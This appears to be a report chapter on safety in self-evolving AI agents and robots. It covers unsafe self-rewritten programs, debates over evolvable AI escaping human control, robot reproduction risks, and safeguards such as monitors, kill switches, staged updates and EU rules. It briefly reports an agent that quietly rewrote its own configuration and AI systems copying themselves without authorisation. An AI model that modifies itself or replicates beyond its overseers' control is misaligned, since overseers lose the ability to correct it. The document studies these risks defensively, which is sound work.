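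Old test scores then kept some unsafe programs in use. In another 48 histories, the researchers used the archive system of the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system called OpenEvolve. The archives ranked programs by scores from before the change, and 22 of the 48 kept selecting an unsafe program through 100 rounds of rewriting. All 22 also contained a correct program. In a shorter comparison, the researchers updated the scores after 20 rounds and let the rewriting continue to round 60. None of the programs then in use were unsafe on the original tests, compared with 22 under the old scores, but three were unsafe on a new set of tests with different combinations of events.

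In the 72 histories, retesting only the program that the language model was about to rewrite left 22 unsafe programs running. Retesting the program that was about to run left none, apart from two failures on the new combinations of events.

Unsafe programs can also stay in use when the rules haven't changed. Many systems keep the current program if every proposed replacement fails its tests, even when the current program has failed too. Zhang and colleagues started from 42 programs known to be unsafe and had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each propose two replacements for each program. In 14 cases, the current program and both replacements failed. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, while going back to the original made all 14 safe. Only the rule for choosing which program to run differed, so it must have caused the difference.

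Repairs also worked better when they started from the original program rather than the failed one. Three other models spent six rounds trying to repair the same 42 programs. At the end, 14 were still unsafe when the models had revised the failed program each time, compared with one when they had revised the original. The benefit varied between models. One repaired its programs from either starting point, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 left far fewer failures overall.

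Safety didn't require giving up the improvements. In the main trial, programs that had to pass the full set of tests were all correct at the end and still cut running costs by more than 43 per cent on average, not counting the cost of testing.

These experiments had favourable conditions. Every history began with a correct program, the rules about permission were explicit, and a program could check every action against them. A cleaning robot has no equally exact test for whether it will damage anything of value. The finding about old scores should still matter for evolved robots if their designers keep an archive of controllers. A controller whose fitness was measured before the furniture moved may still rank first, and it will keep that rank until someone tests it in the rearranged room.

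### Does endless novelty make an agent unpredictable?

The agents discussed so far all tried to get better at something, but an open-ended system has no final goal and keeps producing new things indefinitely. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that such a system must become unpredictable, which would make any safety test go out of date. They use a two-part definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues.

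The first part is novelty. Let Mₜ be everything that an observer has learned by time t, and let L(Mₜ, A) be the observer's error in predicting a later product A of the system. For any times t < t′, there must be a still later time t* with

E[L(Mₜ, Aₜ′)] < E[L(Mₜ, Aₜ*)]

where E is the average over chance. However far ahead the observer looks, something harder to predict will eventually follow. Sheth and colleagues conclude that a system can look safe today and exceed an acceptable level of risk later, and that nobody can rule this out in advance.

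The strongest reply comes from the other half of the same definition, which says that the system must be learnable. For any t < t′ < t*,

E[L(Mₜ, Aₜ*)] > E[L(Mₜ′, Aₜ*)]

The longer an observer watches a system, the better they can predict it. Only someone who stops learning about the system is therefore certain to lose the ability to predict it. People who continue to watch may be able to keep up, just as an office manager can't foresee next year's projects but usually knows roughly what will happen next week.

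However, the definition doesn't guarantee that observers will keep up. Suppose someone stops watching on day 10 and gives the system's actual behaviour on day 100 a probability of 5 per cent. The definition requires only that someone who watches until day 99 give it a higher probability, which could be 60 per cent or just 6 per cent. It also doesn't limit how fast the system produces new things, so people may not have time to study each one. Observers may learn about a new kind of accident only by seeing it happen.

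A separate objection is that unpredictable behaviour need not be dangerous. A program that endlessly composes new melodies may keep surprising people but have no way to cause physical damage. Conversely, the robot vacuum that smeared dirt around a house was working exactly as designed. To conclude that an open-ended system is dangerous, we also need to know what it can affect and how much damage it could do. Sheth and colleagues partly agree, since they accept freer exploration in art and games but want tighter limits in areas such as robotics and medicine.

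The argument is therefore convincing against relying on a single safety test before release, but it doesn't show that supervision must fail. Sheth and colleagues cite a report about OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, in which an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour two weeks later. Comparing the file each morning with the previous day's version would have revealed the new instructions on the first morning, although someone would still have had to judge whether they were dangerous.

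Fully open-ended agents aren't yet in wide use, and most self-evolving agents still work towards a fixed score. Sheth and colleagues expect weaker forms of the same risks in any agent that keeps a memory or changes itself. The next section considers populations that reproduce without any set goal, which come closer to the definition of open-endedness.

### From software to robots

Almost all the evidence on misevolution comes from text and code. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* lists SEAgent, which works from images of a computer screen, as the only exception among the cases of declining safety it reviews. The household tasks that Zhao and colleagues used were simulated, and the agents planned in words.

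Some of the results should carry over to robots that plan with a language model. If such a robot saves lessons about how to finish its jobs, it may also become more willing to carry out dangerous requests. A robot like the lamp-seekers never had the ability to refuse, but it can lose other skills. The robots that evolved to chase others lost the ability to avoid walls because they seldom needed it. A robot that keeps learning in an office could similarly lose its ability to stop for a child if children rarely visit.

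Nguyen and colleagues treat this kind of forgetting as a safety problem. An update can raise a robot's average performance while removing a reaction it needs once a year. They propose that no update should be allowed to weaken a protected set of safety skills, and they know of no humanoid robot that enforces such a rule. A robot does have to forget some things, such as what it knew about a room before the room changed, so designers would need to decide which skills to protect.

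Nguyen and colleagues also add the body as a fifth route of misevolution. A robot relies on an internal model of its own weight, joints and sensors. If its gripper wears down or is replaced, that model becomes wrong, and a simulation that uses it to check the safety of updates can approve a dangerous one. Nguyen and colleagues suggest allowing only small corrections after a repair, and larger ones as the robot's predictions become reliable again.

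A robot's body also makes it harder to go back to an earlier version of its controller. The original programs in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* worked as well at the end as at the start, but a robot's original controller was made for a new machine and may no longer be safe after three years of wear. The section after next covers how to approve and reverse updates on such machines.

None of these experiments measured how much a physical robot damages its surroundings while it updates itself over months. Nguyen and colleagues found no benchmark designed for humanoids that keep changing themselves, and they consider this the most important gap in the field. They propose recording, after every update, whether the robot still meets its safety requirements, and reporting the share of updates after which it doesn't. They also warn that a fixed test could give too favorable a result for a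 robot that chooses what it practices, because the robot may avoid the situations in which it would fail.

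## Could machines that reproduce and evolve escape human control?

An owner can switch off a single agent that has become unsafe. If agents make altered copies of themselves, the owner has to stop every copy, because any survivors will produce the next generation. Physical robots can't yet reproduce on their own, because they need a factory to build their offspring and people to supply it with parts. Software is far easier to copy. In 2026 two biologists, an AI researcher and a philosopher debated in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) how close AI is to evolving without human control.

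### How far physical robots have got

The lamp-seeking robots exchanged numbers but kept the bodies people built for them. In *Evolution of Things*, Eiben, Ferreira and colleagues (2011) call this weakly embodied evolution because only the software evolves. In strongly embodied evolution the bodies evolve too, so every birth requires a new machine.

In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) divide robot reproduction into two steps. First, a computer creates a new genome, as it would in a simulation. Then a person or a machine builds the robot that the genome describes, which is much harder.

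In 2005 a group of modular robots built replicas of themselves, but the copies were identical, so there was no variation for selection to act on. In 2015 researchers used partly automated equipment to build successive generations of robots from genomes, one robot at a time. In the Robot Baby Project of 2016, robots shared an environment and their offspring joined them there. None of the robots in the 2015 and 2016 projects had sensors.

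The Autonomous Robot Evolution project (ARE), run by British and Dutch universities, then automated the construction. *Practical hardware for evolvable robots* (Angus, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) describes the process. A computer evolves a body plan in simulation, and a 3D printer makes a plastic skeleton. A robot arm pushes in a "head" containing a battery and a small computer, lifts the skeleton off the printer, clips on wheels, joints or sensors, and plugs in their cables. The new robot receives its controller wirelessly.

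Nobody has to touch the robot during assembly, but its wheels, joints, sensors and heads are ready-made. In 2011 *Evolution of Things* described the self-replication of basic parts such as motors, gears and microchips as unsolved even in principle, and ARE worked around that problem. Its robots also have no printer or assembly arm of their own, so they can't reproduce outside the facility.

Even with ready-made parts, the equipment could build only a narrow range of bodies. The printer's plate is 280 mm on each side and the base for the head takes up about 130 mm of that, which leaves a 75 mm margin around it for evolution to use. Because the printer builds upwards from a flat plate, every robot has a flat underside, and the power supply can support at most four legs strong enough to walk on. Evolution produced many flat, ring-shaped robots that differed little from one another. When the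 researchers discarded designs they couldn't build, they also cut off family lines that might have led to better ones. Angus and colleagues present the project as a set of lessons, not as a successful system for others to copy.

Newer work has mostly stayed in simulation. *Natural Selection via Foundation Models for Soft Robot Evolution* (2025) evolved simulated soft robots of up to 25 blocks, replacing the worse half of a population of 30 in each generation. *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (2026) ran both evolution and learning entirely in simulation, producing robots that handle objects but can't move from place to place. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) calls the evolution of hardware a longer-term target. *Machine Zygote* (2026), a study of how an artificial agent can inherit from two parents, leaves a physical version for the future.

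In 2021, Eiben and colleagues expected the first robots that reproduce and evolve at least partly on their own to arrive within a decade, by about 2031. In *Autonomous (re)production, learning and bio-inspired robotics workshop* (2024), Tyrrell, Hart and colleagues, who include leaders of the ARE project, write only that machines can take over fabrication "in some circumstances".

### Multiplication, maladaptation and domination

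Eiben and colleagues name three risks of such robots. They argue that the robots could be dangerous without human-level intelligence, because animals such as ants and wasps achieve a lot through numbers and cooperation.

*Multiplication* is uncontrolled population growth. Robots that are harmless alone might together use up space, energy or raw materials, much as a swarm of locusts strips a region of its crops. Suppose ten robots could each build one copy a month, and every copy could do the same. After a year there would be 40,960 robots (10 × 2¹²), and after two years about 168 million if the materials lasted. If a factory instead added ten robots a month to the original ten, there would be only 130 after one year and 250 after two.

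*Maladaptation* means that robots evolve behaviour that helps with their task but harms people. Robots that need stone might dismantle houses for it, and robots that need rubber might cut up car tyres. These are negative side effects like those in earlier sections, but here robots also inherit the behaviour that causes them. A robot that gets stone faster by damaging houses will have more offspring, and they will do the same.

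*Domination* is the most speculative of the three. Robots might become so much more capable or dependable than people that they end up arranging people's lives, as a parent does for a child. People would lose some of their independence, even if nobody was physically harmed.

### One place to reproduce

To limit these risks, Eiben and colleagues propose that robots should reproduce only in one or a few central facilities. The staff could count the robots, cap the number built each day and test each newborn before releasing it. They could also inspect each genome before building a robot from it, and destroy any genome that failed a safety check. If something went wrong, a "kill switch" would shut down all reproduction.

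*Evolution of Things* (2011) already included the kill switch, but its aim was nearly the opposite of a central facility. It defined embodied artificial evolution as a process in which individuals select and reproduce by themselves, without central direction, so that the population can grow or shrink on its own. It also warned of "runaway evolution", in which the population grows without control and perhaps develops unwanted new features.

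One answer was to run such experiments in sealed laboratories, as biologists do with dangerous germs. But isolation would rule out uses such as robot companions or waste-eating organisms, which have to live among people, so *Evolution of Things* called for a switch to shut the system down. It also proposed a "freeze switch", which would stop further evolution but leave the existing machines running. The 2021 proposal applies control earlier, before a new robot exists.

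Confining reproduction to a central facility works well against multiplication, and at present it takes no special effort to enforce because robots have nowhere else to reproduce. It works less well against maladaptation. A short trial without harm is weak evidence that a robot is safe, and the staff can't add together the trial hours of many newborns because each has a different body and controller. A cap on births wouldn't prevent domination, because domination wouldn't depend on the number of robots.

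Eiben and colleagues also suggest forecasting the course of evolution with detailed simulations, though they concede that this is not yet possible. They would also give robots safe goals from the start. Mutation can change those goals like any other feature, so the facility would have to check that every newborn robot still had them. People might also become fond of certain robots and hesitate to stop them, which would favour whatever features made those robots likeable.

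### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, which Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published in PNAS in April 2026, extends the argument from robots to AI in general. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. The abstract contrasts a breeder scenario, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, with an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

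Evolution happens whenever things are copied, the copies differ in ways they pass on, and some versions spread more than others. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) points out that AI models already meet these conditions, since developers copy them, alter them and reuse the ones that perform best. The disagreement is therefore about who or what selects the models that get copied.

The best evidence about ecosystems without a breeder comes from small digital worlds. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes one of the paper's main examples, Tierra, which Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago. Programs in Tierra copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time without a fitness function. Some evolved into parasites that skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying and took what they needed from their neighbours.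 Their hosts evolved resistance, and when cooperative programs appeared, cheats spread among them. Tierra shows that selfish behaviour can evolve without intelligence, although its programs never left their enclosed environment.

Müller and his co-authors also doubt that breeding AI is as safe as breeding animals. Farmers have selected cattle for traits such as milk yield, which don't help a cow escape. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the researchers expect AI developers to keep selecting for cognitive ability, which could make the systems better at deceiving people and harder to control.

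### Why partial control selects for resistance

The press release also gives their central warning, that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will favour the variants that escape it. Antibiotic resistance is the familiar example. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about it in his 1945 Nobel lecture, shortly after the first modern antibiotic became available. Stewart (2023), in *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk*, notes that resistant bacteria now cause thousands of deaths every year.

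A short calculation shows how a rare variant takes over. Suppose that one bacterium in a million is resistant. Each round of treatment spares 1 per cent of the ordinary bacteria and 50 per cent of the resistant ones, and the survivors then multiply until the population is back to its old size. If r and s are the shares of resistant and ordinary bacteria that survive a round, then after n rounds

ratio of resistant to ordinary bacteria = starting ratio × (r/s)ⁿ

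Here r/s is 50, so the ratio grows fiftyfold each time.

| Round of treatment | Resistant share beforehand | Bacteria killed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 0.005% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 98.9% |
| 4 | 11% | 93.6% |
| 5 | 86% | 56.8% |
| 6 | 99.7% | 50.2% |

The treatment seems to work almost perfectly for three rounds. A doctor who counted only dead bacteria would have hardly any warning before the fourth round, and by the fifth the treatment is failing. The treatment helped the resistant bacteria by removing nearly all their competitors, but it didn't create them.

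The calculation assumes that resistant bacteria multiply as fast as ordinary ones and that the population is large enough to contain some from the start. A population of 100 robots would have only about a one in 10,000 chance of containing a one-in-a-million variant. Software could run in millions of copies, so the comparison with bacteria fits software better than robots. Resistance also spreads only if the survivors reproduce. If a control stops every copy, nothing remains to select, which is why Müller and his co-authors want human control over the reproduction of AI to be central and complete.

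The same logic applies inside a central robot facility if the staff breed from the robots that pass their tests. Harmful designs would then reproduce only if the tests missed them.

### Boudry's reply

The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in a letter to PNAS in July 2026 that the danger is further away than the paper suggests. The letter condenses an essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, in which Boudry argues that people have domesticated today's AI by deciding which systems to copy and which to discard. People mostly choose obedient and helpful systems, so selection works against selfishness.

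This argument depends on defining domestication as control over reproduction. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* classes dogs as domesticated because breeders decide which of them mate, and house cats as only partly domesticated because most roam unsupervised. *The Selfish Machine*, an earlier paper by Boudry and Simon Friederich, accepts that AI could gravely endanger people if it went "feral" and reproduced without supervision.

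The two sides disagree about particular systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, an archive of coding agents that rewrite themselves. Müller and his co-authors see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that its designers are still the breeders, because they chose the programming tests that determine which agents have offspring.

Openly available models are a harder case, because thousands of users can copy and modify them. The PNAS paper compares this to ecology, while Boudry compares it to medieval farmers breeding crops without a central plan. If some users breed AI to be addictive or to attack others, Boudry attributes the harm to those users rather than to blind evolution. This distinction is important for prevention because laws and prices can change what human breeders choose, but an ecosystem has no breeders to influence.

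Boudry also denies that greater ability makes a system harder to control, and cites chess programs, which far surpass the best human players but are as easy to switch off as ever. This is weak evidence about agents in general, because a chess program can only choose moves.

Boudry expects that if some AI did go feral, a long arms race would follow, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with neither side winning for good. Parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, which is a reason to doubt that feral AI would end humanity. But the comparison doesn't imply that the harm would be small, because a species can survive a parasite that kills many of its members.

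### The answer from Müller and colleagues

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding under human control can go wrong. As AI becomes more complex, breeders can judge it only by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour may miss rare catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that there is some risk but responds that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Their ignorance was tolerable partly because a single bad dog can do only limited damage before someone stops it, whereas a rare fault in a widely used AI model would be present in every copy.

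Müller and colleagues' position on timing seems to have hardened between April and July. The April paper held that known agents were not capable of full self-replication, according to The Brighter Side of News. In July, Müller and colleagues cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without explicit instruction, and others in which the copying was unauthorised. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but argue that the ability makes a move to an ecosystem possible.

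They also appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, and blames resistance to nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuel pollution. This part of the dispute is about how to act under uncertainty, so better knowledge of AI evolution would not fully resolve it.

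### Which fact would decide?

Both sides think blind evolution of AI outside human control would be dangerous, and both distinguish it from breeding. Boudry supports the authors' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents, and considers it plausible that someone will eventually release one, by accident or on purpose. The two sides still disagree about whether current AI development is close to producing a population of agents that evolves blindly outside human control.

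*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) suggests asking of any system, "Can this system become a lineage?" It lists five properties to check. The table applies them to three of the systems described so far.

| Property | Tierra | Darwin Gödel Machine | ARE robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes its own copies | Yes | Only when the surrounding program selects it | No, a printer and a robot arm build them |
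| Passes on its features | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has a source of variation | Mutation | Edits by a language model | Mutation and mixing of genomes |
| What determines success | Competition for memory and processor time | Coding tests that people chose | A task score that people chose |
| Access to the outside world | None | None, it runs in a sandbox | A test arena |

Tierra lacks only access to the outside world. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the ARE robots lack that access too, along with independent copying and selection that people don't control.

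The answer depends on whether any AI population outside the laboratory keeps reproducing when nobody chooses to copy it, and whether its inherited differences affect which versions spread. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents would have no more descendants if people stopped running it, as Boudry's account predicts. The ecosystem that Müller and colleagues fear would have begun if another population kept growing after its users abandoned it and its later versions spread better than the earlier ones.

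Observers would need to follow several generations to tell whether machines can evolve, because a machine can copy itself without evolving. The modular robots of 2005 did so, since every copy was the same. Following generations would be easier if developers kept the records of descent that Rana and Singh recommend for prompts, memories, tools and model versions.

The answer is much clearer for physical robots. If people stopped delivering motors, batteries and microchips to the ARE facility, it would stop building robots once its stock ran out.

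## What safeguards suit a machine that never stops running?

Suppose a family buys a two-legged household robot at the end of January 2027. It weighs 50 kg and spends its days clearing tables, carrying laundry and fetching things. A language model plans the chores and a learned controller moves the body. Both change during the year through the maker's updates and what the robot learns in the house. Most of the safeguards this robot needs would suit an evolved controller equally well, because they don't depend on how the behaviour arose.

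### Limits on force, speed and access

Before the robot learns anything, the maker can limit what it can do. The maker can fit motors too weak to crush a hand, cap the walking speed, and give the robot no key to the medicine cupboard and no access to the family's bank account. These limits hold no matter how the controller changes, as long as the learning software can't alter them.

A lower speed helps in two ways. The energy of a collision grows with the square of the speed, so at 0.5 metres per second the robot hits with a quarter of the energy it has at 1 metre per second. It also stops sooner. If the robot moves at speed v, takes t seconds to react and then slows at a constant rate a, its stopping distance is

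v·t + v²/(2a)

With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 45 cm at the higher speed and 16 cm at the lower one.

Such limits reduce the damage from violent failures, whatever their cause. They don't prevent harmful acts that take little force, such as leaving a toy on the stairs or putting bleach among the soft drinks. Limits on access can also block useful service. When Waymo temporarily kept its cars off freeways, the cars could no longer enter closed freeway lanes, but passengers also lost all freeway trips.

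### A monitor that can override the controller

A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks the controller's commands while the robot works, and blocks or changes any that would break a safety rule. One common design uses a control barrier function. Engineers choose a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The monitor then allows only commands that satisfy

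rate of change of h ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive number that sets how quickly the robot may approach the edge. Let h be the distance to the nearest person minus half a metre, and let α be 1 per second. At 1.5 metres from someone who is standing still, the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second. At 75 cm it may approach at 0.25 metres per second, and at 50 cm it may come no closer. If a toddler 1.5 metres away runs towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, the rule requires the robot to back away at 0.5.

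Nguyen and colleagues describe a version that widens the margin when the robot is unsure where a person's hand will move next. They also cite the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid that learned to climb stairs and avoid obstacles with a constraint of this kind built into its training, so it needed no separate monitor. A household robot that keeps learning would still need a monitor, since later updates could weaken the trained behavior.

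For software agents, the same survey cites ShieldAgent, a program that turns written policies into rules and checks another agent's actions against them. Its recall was 90.1 per cent, so it missed about one violation in ten. If a household monitor prevented the same share of harms, a fleet that would otherwise cause 88 harms a year would still cause about 9. That estimate is optimistic, because ShieldAgent had explicit policies to enforce and no policy covers every way to damage a home.

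A monitor can also share the controller's blind spots. If both use the same cameras, neither will detect a glass door. False alarms are another problem. If the monitor wrongly blocked one in every 1,000 movements, a robot that makes 10,000 a day would halt ten times a day, and the family would soon look for a way to switch the monitor off.

### Why a sudden stop can cause harm

Cutting the power is a reasonable way to stop a small robot on wheels. A humanoid, however, needs continuous control to stay upright, as Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* explains. If someone cuts the power to a 50 kg humanoid while it is carrying a pan of soup downstairs, it will fall. Stopping a software agent halfway through a job can also do damage, for instance if it has deleted the old copy of a file but not yet saved the new one.

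The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), accounts for this danger. An emergency stop must end the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and it may trigger protective movements. The machine must not drop what it is holding, and a failure of its power supply or network connection must not create a hazard. The regulation also allows a stop that leaves the motors powered, provided the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition.

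A humanoid therefore needs more than one way to stop. If its arm is pressing someone against a wall, the arm should release at once while the legs keep the robot balanced. If the robot is on the stairs and nobody is in danger, it can finish the step, put down its load and sit on the floor before cutting the power.

When a robot can't avoid falling, it can still limit the damage. Nguyen and colleagues describe SafeFall, in which a small neural network predicts falls and hands control to a protective routine that spreads the impact. Researchers tested it on a full-sized humanoid by pulling it over with a rope at 3 metres per second. The routine protects the robot's vulnerable parts, which doesn't necessarily protect a child standing next to it.

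A stop button helps only if someone notices the danger in time. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to avoid designs that make people concentrate on monitoring for long periods, which fits research on how quickly attention fades. It also treats emergency stops as a backup for other safeguards, not a substitute.

### Releasing an update in stages

In March the maker has a new controller ready for its 10,000 robots. The maker could send it to a few homes first and wait. Suppose the controller has a new fault that causes harm once in 10,000 hours on average. The table shows what would happen in the first week.

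| Homes that get the update | Hours of operation | Chance of at least one harm | Average number of harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,680 | 15% | 0.17 |
| 100 | 16,800 | 81% | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 1,680,000 | Nearly 100% | 168 |

A week in 100 homes would probably reveal the fault with one or two harms, whereas a general release would cause about 168. This assumes that families notice and report the harm, and that the first 100 homes resemble the rest. If the maker relies on volunteers without small children, it may learn nothing about how the robot behaves around toddlers.

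A one-week stage also misses slow damage, such as a heavy cabinet gradually shifting. Waymo's school-bus fault affected only certain software versions, so a staged release might have caught it, but only if the first cars to receive those versions had met a stopped school bus. The arithmetic is a good argument for staged release, but there seems to be no published trial measuring how much harm it prevents in household robots.

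Staging, or trying an update in some homes before others, works for updates that many robots share. What a robot learns in one house can't be tried in other homes first, so the check has to be part of the robot's own updating process.

### Two loops, with a test between them

Nguyen and colleagues propose a safeguard for humanoid robots that change their own software, which divides the robot's activity into two loops. In the fast loop, which takes milliseconds to seconds, the robot senses and acts while its software stays fixed. In the slow loop, which takes hours to months, it uses its experience to propose changes to its controller, perception, memory, planning or model of its own body. A change takes effect only if it passes a series of tests, starting with those that need the fewest resources.

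Suppose that by May the robot has learned to carry plates faster by cutting the corner behind the sofa. The first test, a trust region, limits how much a single update may change the robot's controller. The new route requires only a small change, so the update passes. But a small change can still be dangerous, and many small ones can add up.

A verification gate then tests the update in a physics simulator or a learned model of the world. This would catch a route on which the robot hits the sofa or drops the plates, but would miss anything the simulation leaves out, such as a toddler sitting behind the sofa.

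The next test, which Nguyen and colleagues call monotonicity, rejects any update that weakens one of a protected set of safety skills. It blocks the faster robot's update only if someone thought to include stopping for a child hidden by furniture in that set.

The final test checks whether the robot's goals still match what its owner and users want. This matters most for a robot that writes its own rewards or practice tasks, because people may never have read them.

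People also keep the power to pause all updating, restore an earlier version, and lock critical parts such as a proven walking controller. Only this layer can still help once a bad update is running.

Researchers have tested some of these layers separately, but no humanoid yet uses the whole scheme, because none enforces the rule about safety skills. The best evidence for testing each update comes from software. In their experiments on rewritten permission checks, Zhang and colleagues prevented nearly all the unsafe outcomes by retesting whichever program was about to run and restoring the original if it failed.

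Testing updates one at a time can also miss how they interact. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a regulation think tank, gives the example of a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery. Two others use that score, one to advise on anaesthetic doses and one to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. A planned update makes the score more accurate for elderly patients. But the other two systems were validated by their makers on the old scores, so the alarm may now work less well even though nobody has changed it. In the household robot, a more accurate camera model could similarly make a monitor less reliable if engineers had tuned it to the old model's errors.

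### Four measures and the missing protections

A single test score can't show how well a robot performs as it changes, so Nguyen and colleagues propose tracking four measures over its working life. For example, if the family rearranges the living room, the robot's usefulness might drop from 0.90 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, then rise to 0.70, 0.80 and 0.87 after three updates.

The adaptation rate is 1/Δ, where Δ is the number of updates the robot needs to get back to nearly its old level. If "nearly" means within 5 per cent, the target is 0.855. The robot reaches it after the third update, so the rate is 1/3.

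The transient cost is the total usefulness lost along the way:

(0.90 − 0.50) + (0.90 − 0.70) + (0.90 − 0.80) + (0.90 − 0.87) = 0.73

The forgetting rate is the average drop in each skill from its best past level. Suppose three of four skills are unchanged, but the robot's success at stopping for a child has fallen from 0.99 to 0.79. The average drop is only 0.05, which hides the most dangerous change. The fourth measure, the share of updates after which the robot violates its safety requirements, is meant to catch such cases. But it counts violations without weighing their severity, so a slightly worse grip on a cup would count as much as a failure to stop for the child.

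The survey names two main gaps, but its introduction and conclusion differ on the second. The first is that no current humanoid protects its safety skills from being weakened by other updates. In the introduction, the second is that safeguards mostly don't account for changes in the robot's body. In the conclusion, it is the lack of an accepted benchmark for robots that improve while their surroundings and bodies change. All three gaps are real, and without a benchmark it is hard to tell whether anyone has closed the other two.

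### What the robot should remember

Some changes to the robot's behaviour come from stored information rather than from its controller. For example, in June the family tells the robot to let a guest called Maria in on Saturday. If the robot later shortens its note to "Maria may come in", the permission no longer has an end date, and Maria can still enter in October.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, review this problem for agents built on language models. By their definition, an always-on agent doesn't have to run every second. What matters is that information from earlier sessions can shape or authorise what it does later. They suggest six questions to ask about each stored item:

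- What permits it to influence an action?
- Which people, tasks and times does it apply to?
- Can anyone revise, replace or lock it?
- Where did it come from, and how has it changed since?
- Can people undo its effects if it turns out to be wrong?
- Is it evidence, a preference, a rule, a skill or a commitment to act?

These questions suggest that an agent should keep an item only while someone can say who authorised it, where it applies and how to remove it, though they don't settle which items it should keep. For the household robot, the answers might look like this.

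| Stored item | Who may change it | When it applies | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blue vase is fragile | Anyone in the family | During every task | Someone reports that the vase has gone |
| Maria may come in | An adult in the family | On Saturday only | It expires on Saturday night |
| Never lift the baby | An adult, after confirming twice | Always | An adult withdraws it |
| The faster route with the plates | The robot, if the update passes its tests | When carrying plates | An adult or the maker deletes it |

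Deleting the original note about Maria does little to revoke the permission if a summary or a learned routine still contains it. Ding and colleagues therefore want the deletion of an item to extend to everything derived from it. They also want each record to stay linked to its origin, and to gain no authority or scope as the agent summarises and reuses it.

A review of 435 works on the subject found that researchers had concentrated on how agents store and retrieve information, and had paid less attention to how people control, repair or delete it. The strongest evidence that rules for memory can reduce harm is still the experiment by Mao and colleagues, in which checking skills both when saving and when reusing them cut later harm from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent of tasks. The experiment tested a single software agent that had learned from many malicious tasks, so a robot in an ordinary household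 might benefit less.

### Logs and rollback

After an accident, a log can show investigators which version was running, what the robot detected and which update changed its behaviour, though it can't prevent the accident as it happens. The log has to go back far enough to cover earlier learning, because a robot may act in December on something it learned in May. It also can't include anything the sensors missed. A detailed log from a household robot also records the family's private life, so keeping all of it forever would itself be harmful.

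Rollback means restoring an earlier version that worked. It works well when someone detects a bad update soon afterwards, but it can't repair a broken vase or recall an email. It can also be dangerous. If the family replaces the robot's worn gripper in August, restoring July's controller will bring back wrong estimates of the gripper's strength and reach. If they withdraw a cleaner's permission to enter in September, restoring August's memory will make the robot let the cleaner in again. The maker should therefore be able to restore the controller without restoring old permissions, and should retest the old controller on the robot's current body before using it.

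### European rules for machines that change

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions, which cites an official correction to the original date of 14 January. The family buys its robot just after that, but the regulation may not cover the robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under EU rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner plausibly fits that description, but a humanoid that does many kinds of chores is a less clear case. The regulation also excludes machines designed for temporary use in research laboratories, which would leave out most evolved robots built so far.

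For machines it does cover, the regulation has rules on "self-evolving behaviour". Before sale, the maker must assess the machine's risks, including foreseeable hazards from the way it is meant to evolve. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Learning must not change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard. The machine must also be able to record data on the decisions its software-based safety systems make and log the versions of its safety software. The maker must keep the decision data for one year and the version log for five.

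These are sensible requirements for the household robot, but they focus on injury. The regulation is meant to protect property and domestic animals "where appropriate", yet its technical annex defines a hazard as a possible source of injury or damage to health. A robot that breaks a vase without hurting anyone may create no hazard under that definition.

The requirement for outside assessment also covers only some learning programs. The European Parliament's summary *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of product that need an independent assessor, and one of them is safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. That category would include a program that keeps learning to detect people so that it can stop the arm, but not the program that learns to carry plates.

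After a machine is sold, the crucial term is "substantial modification", which means a physical or digital change that the maker did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require new guards or protective devices involving the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Read literally, this definition would exclude a learned habit that raised the risk but required none of these.

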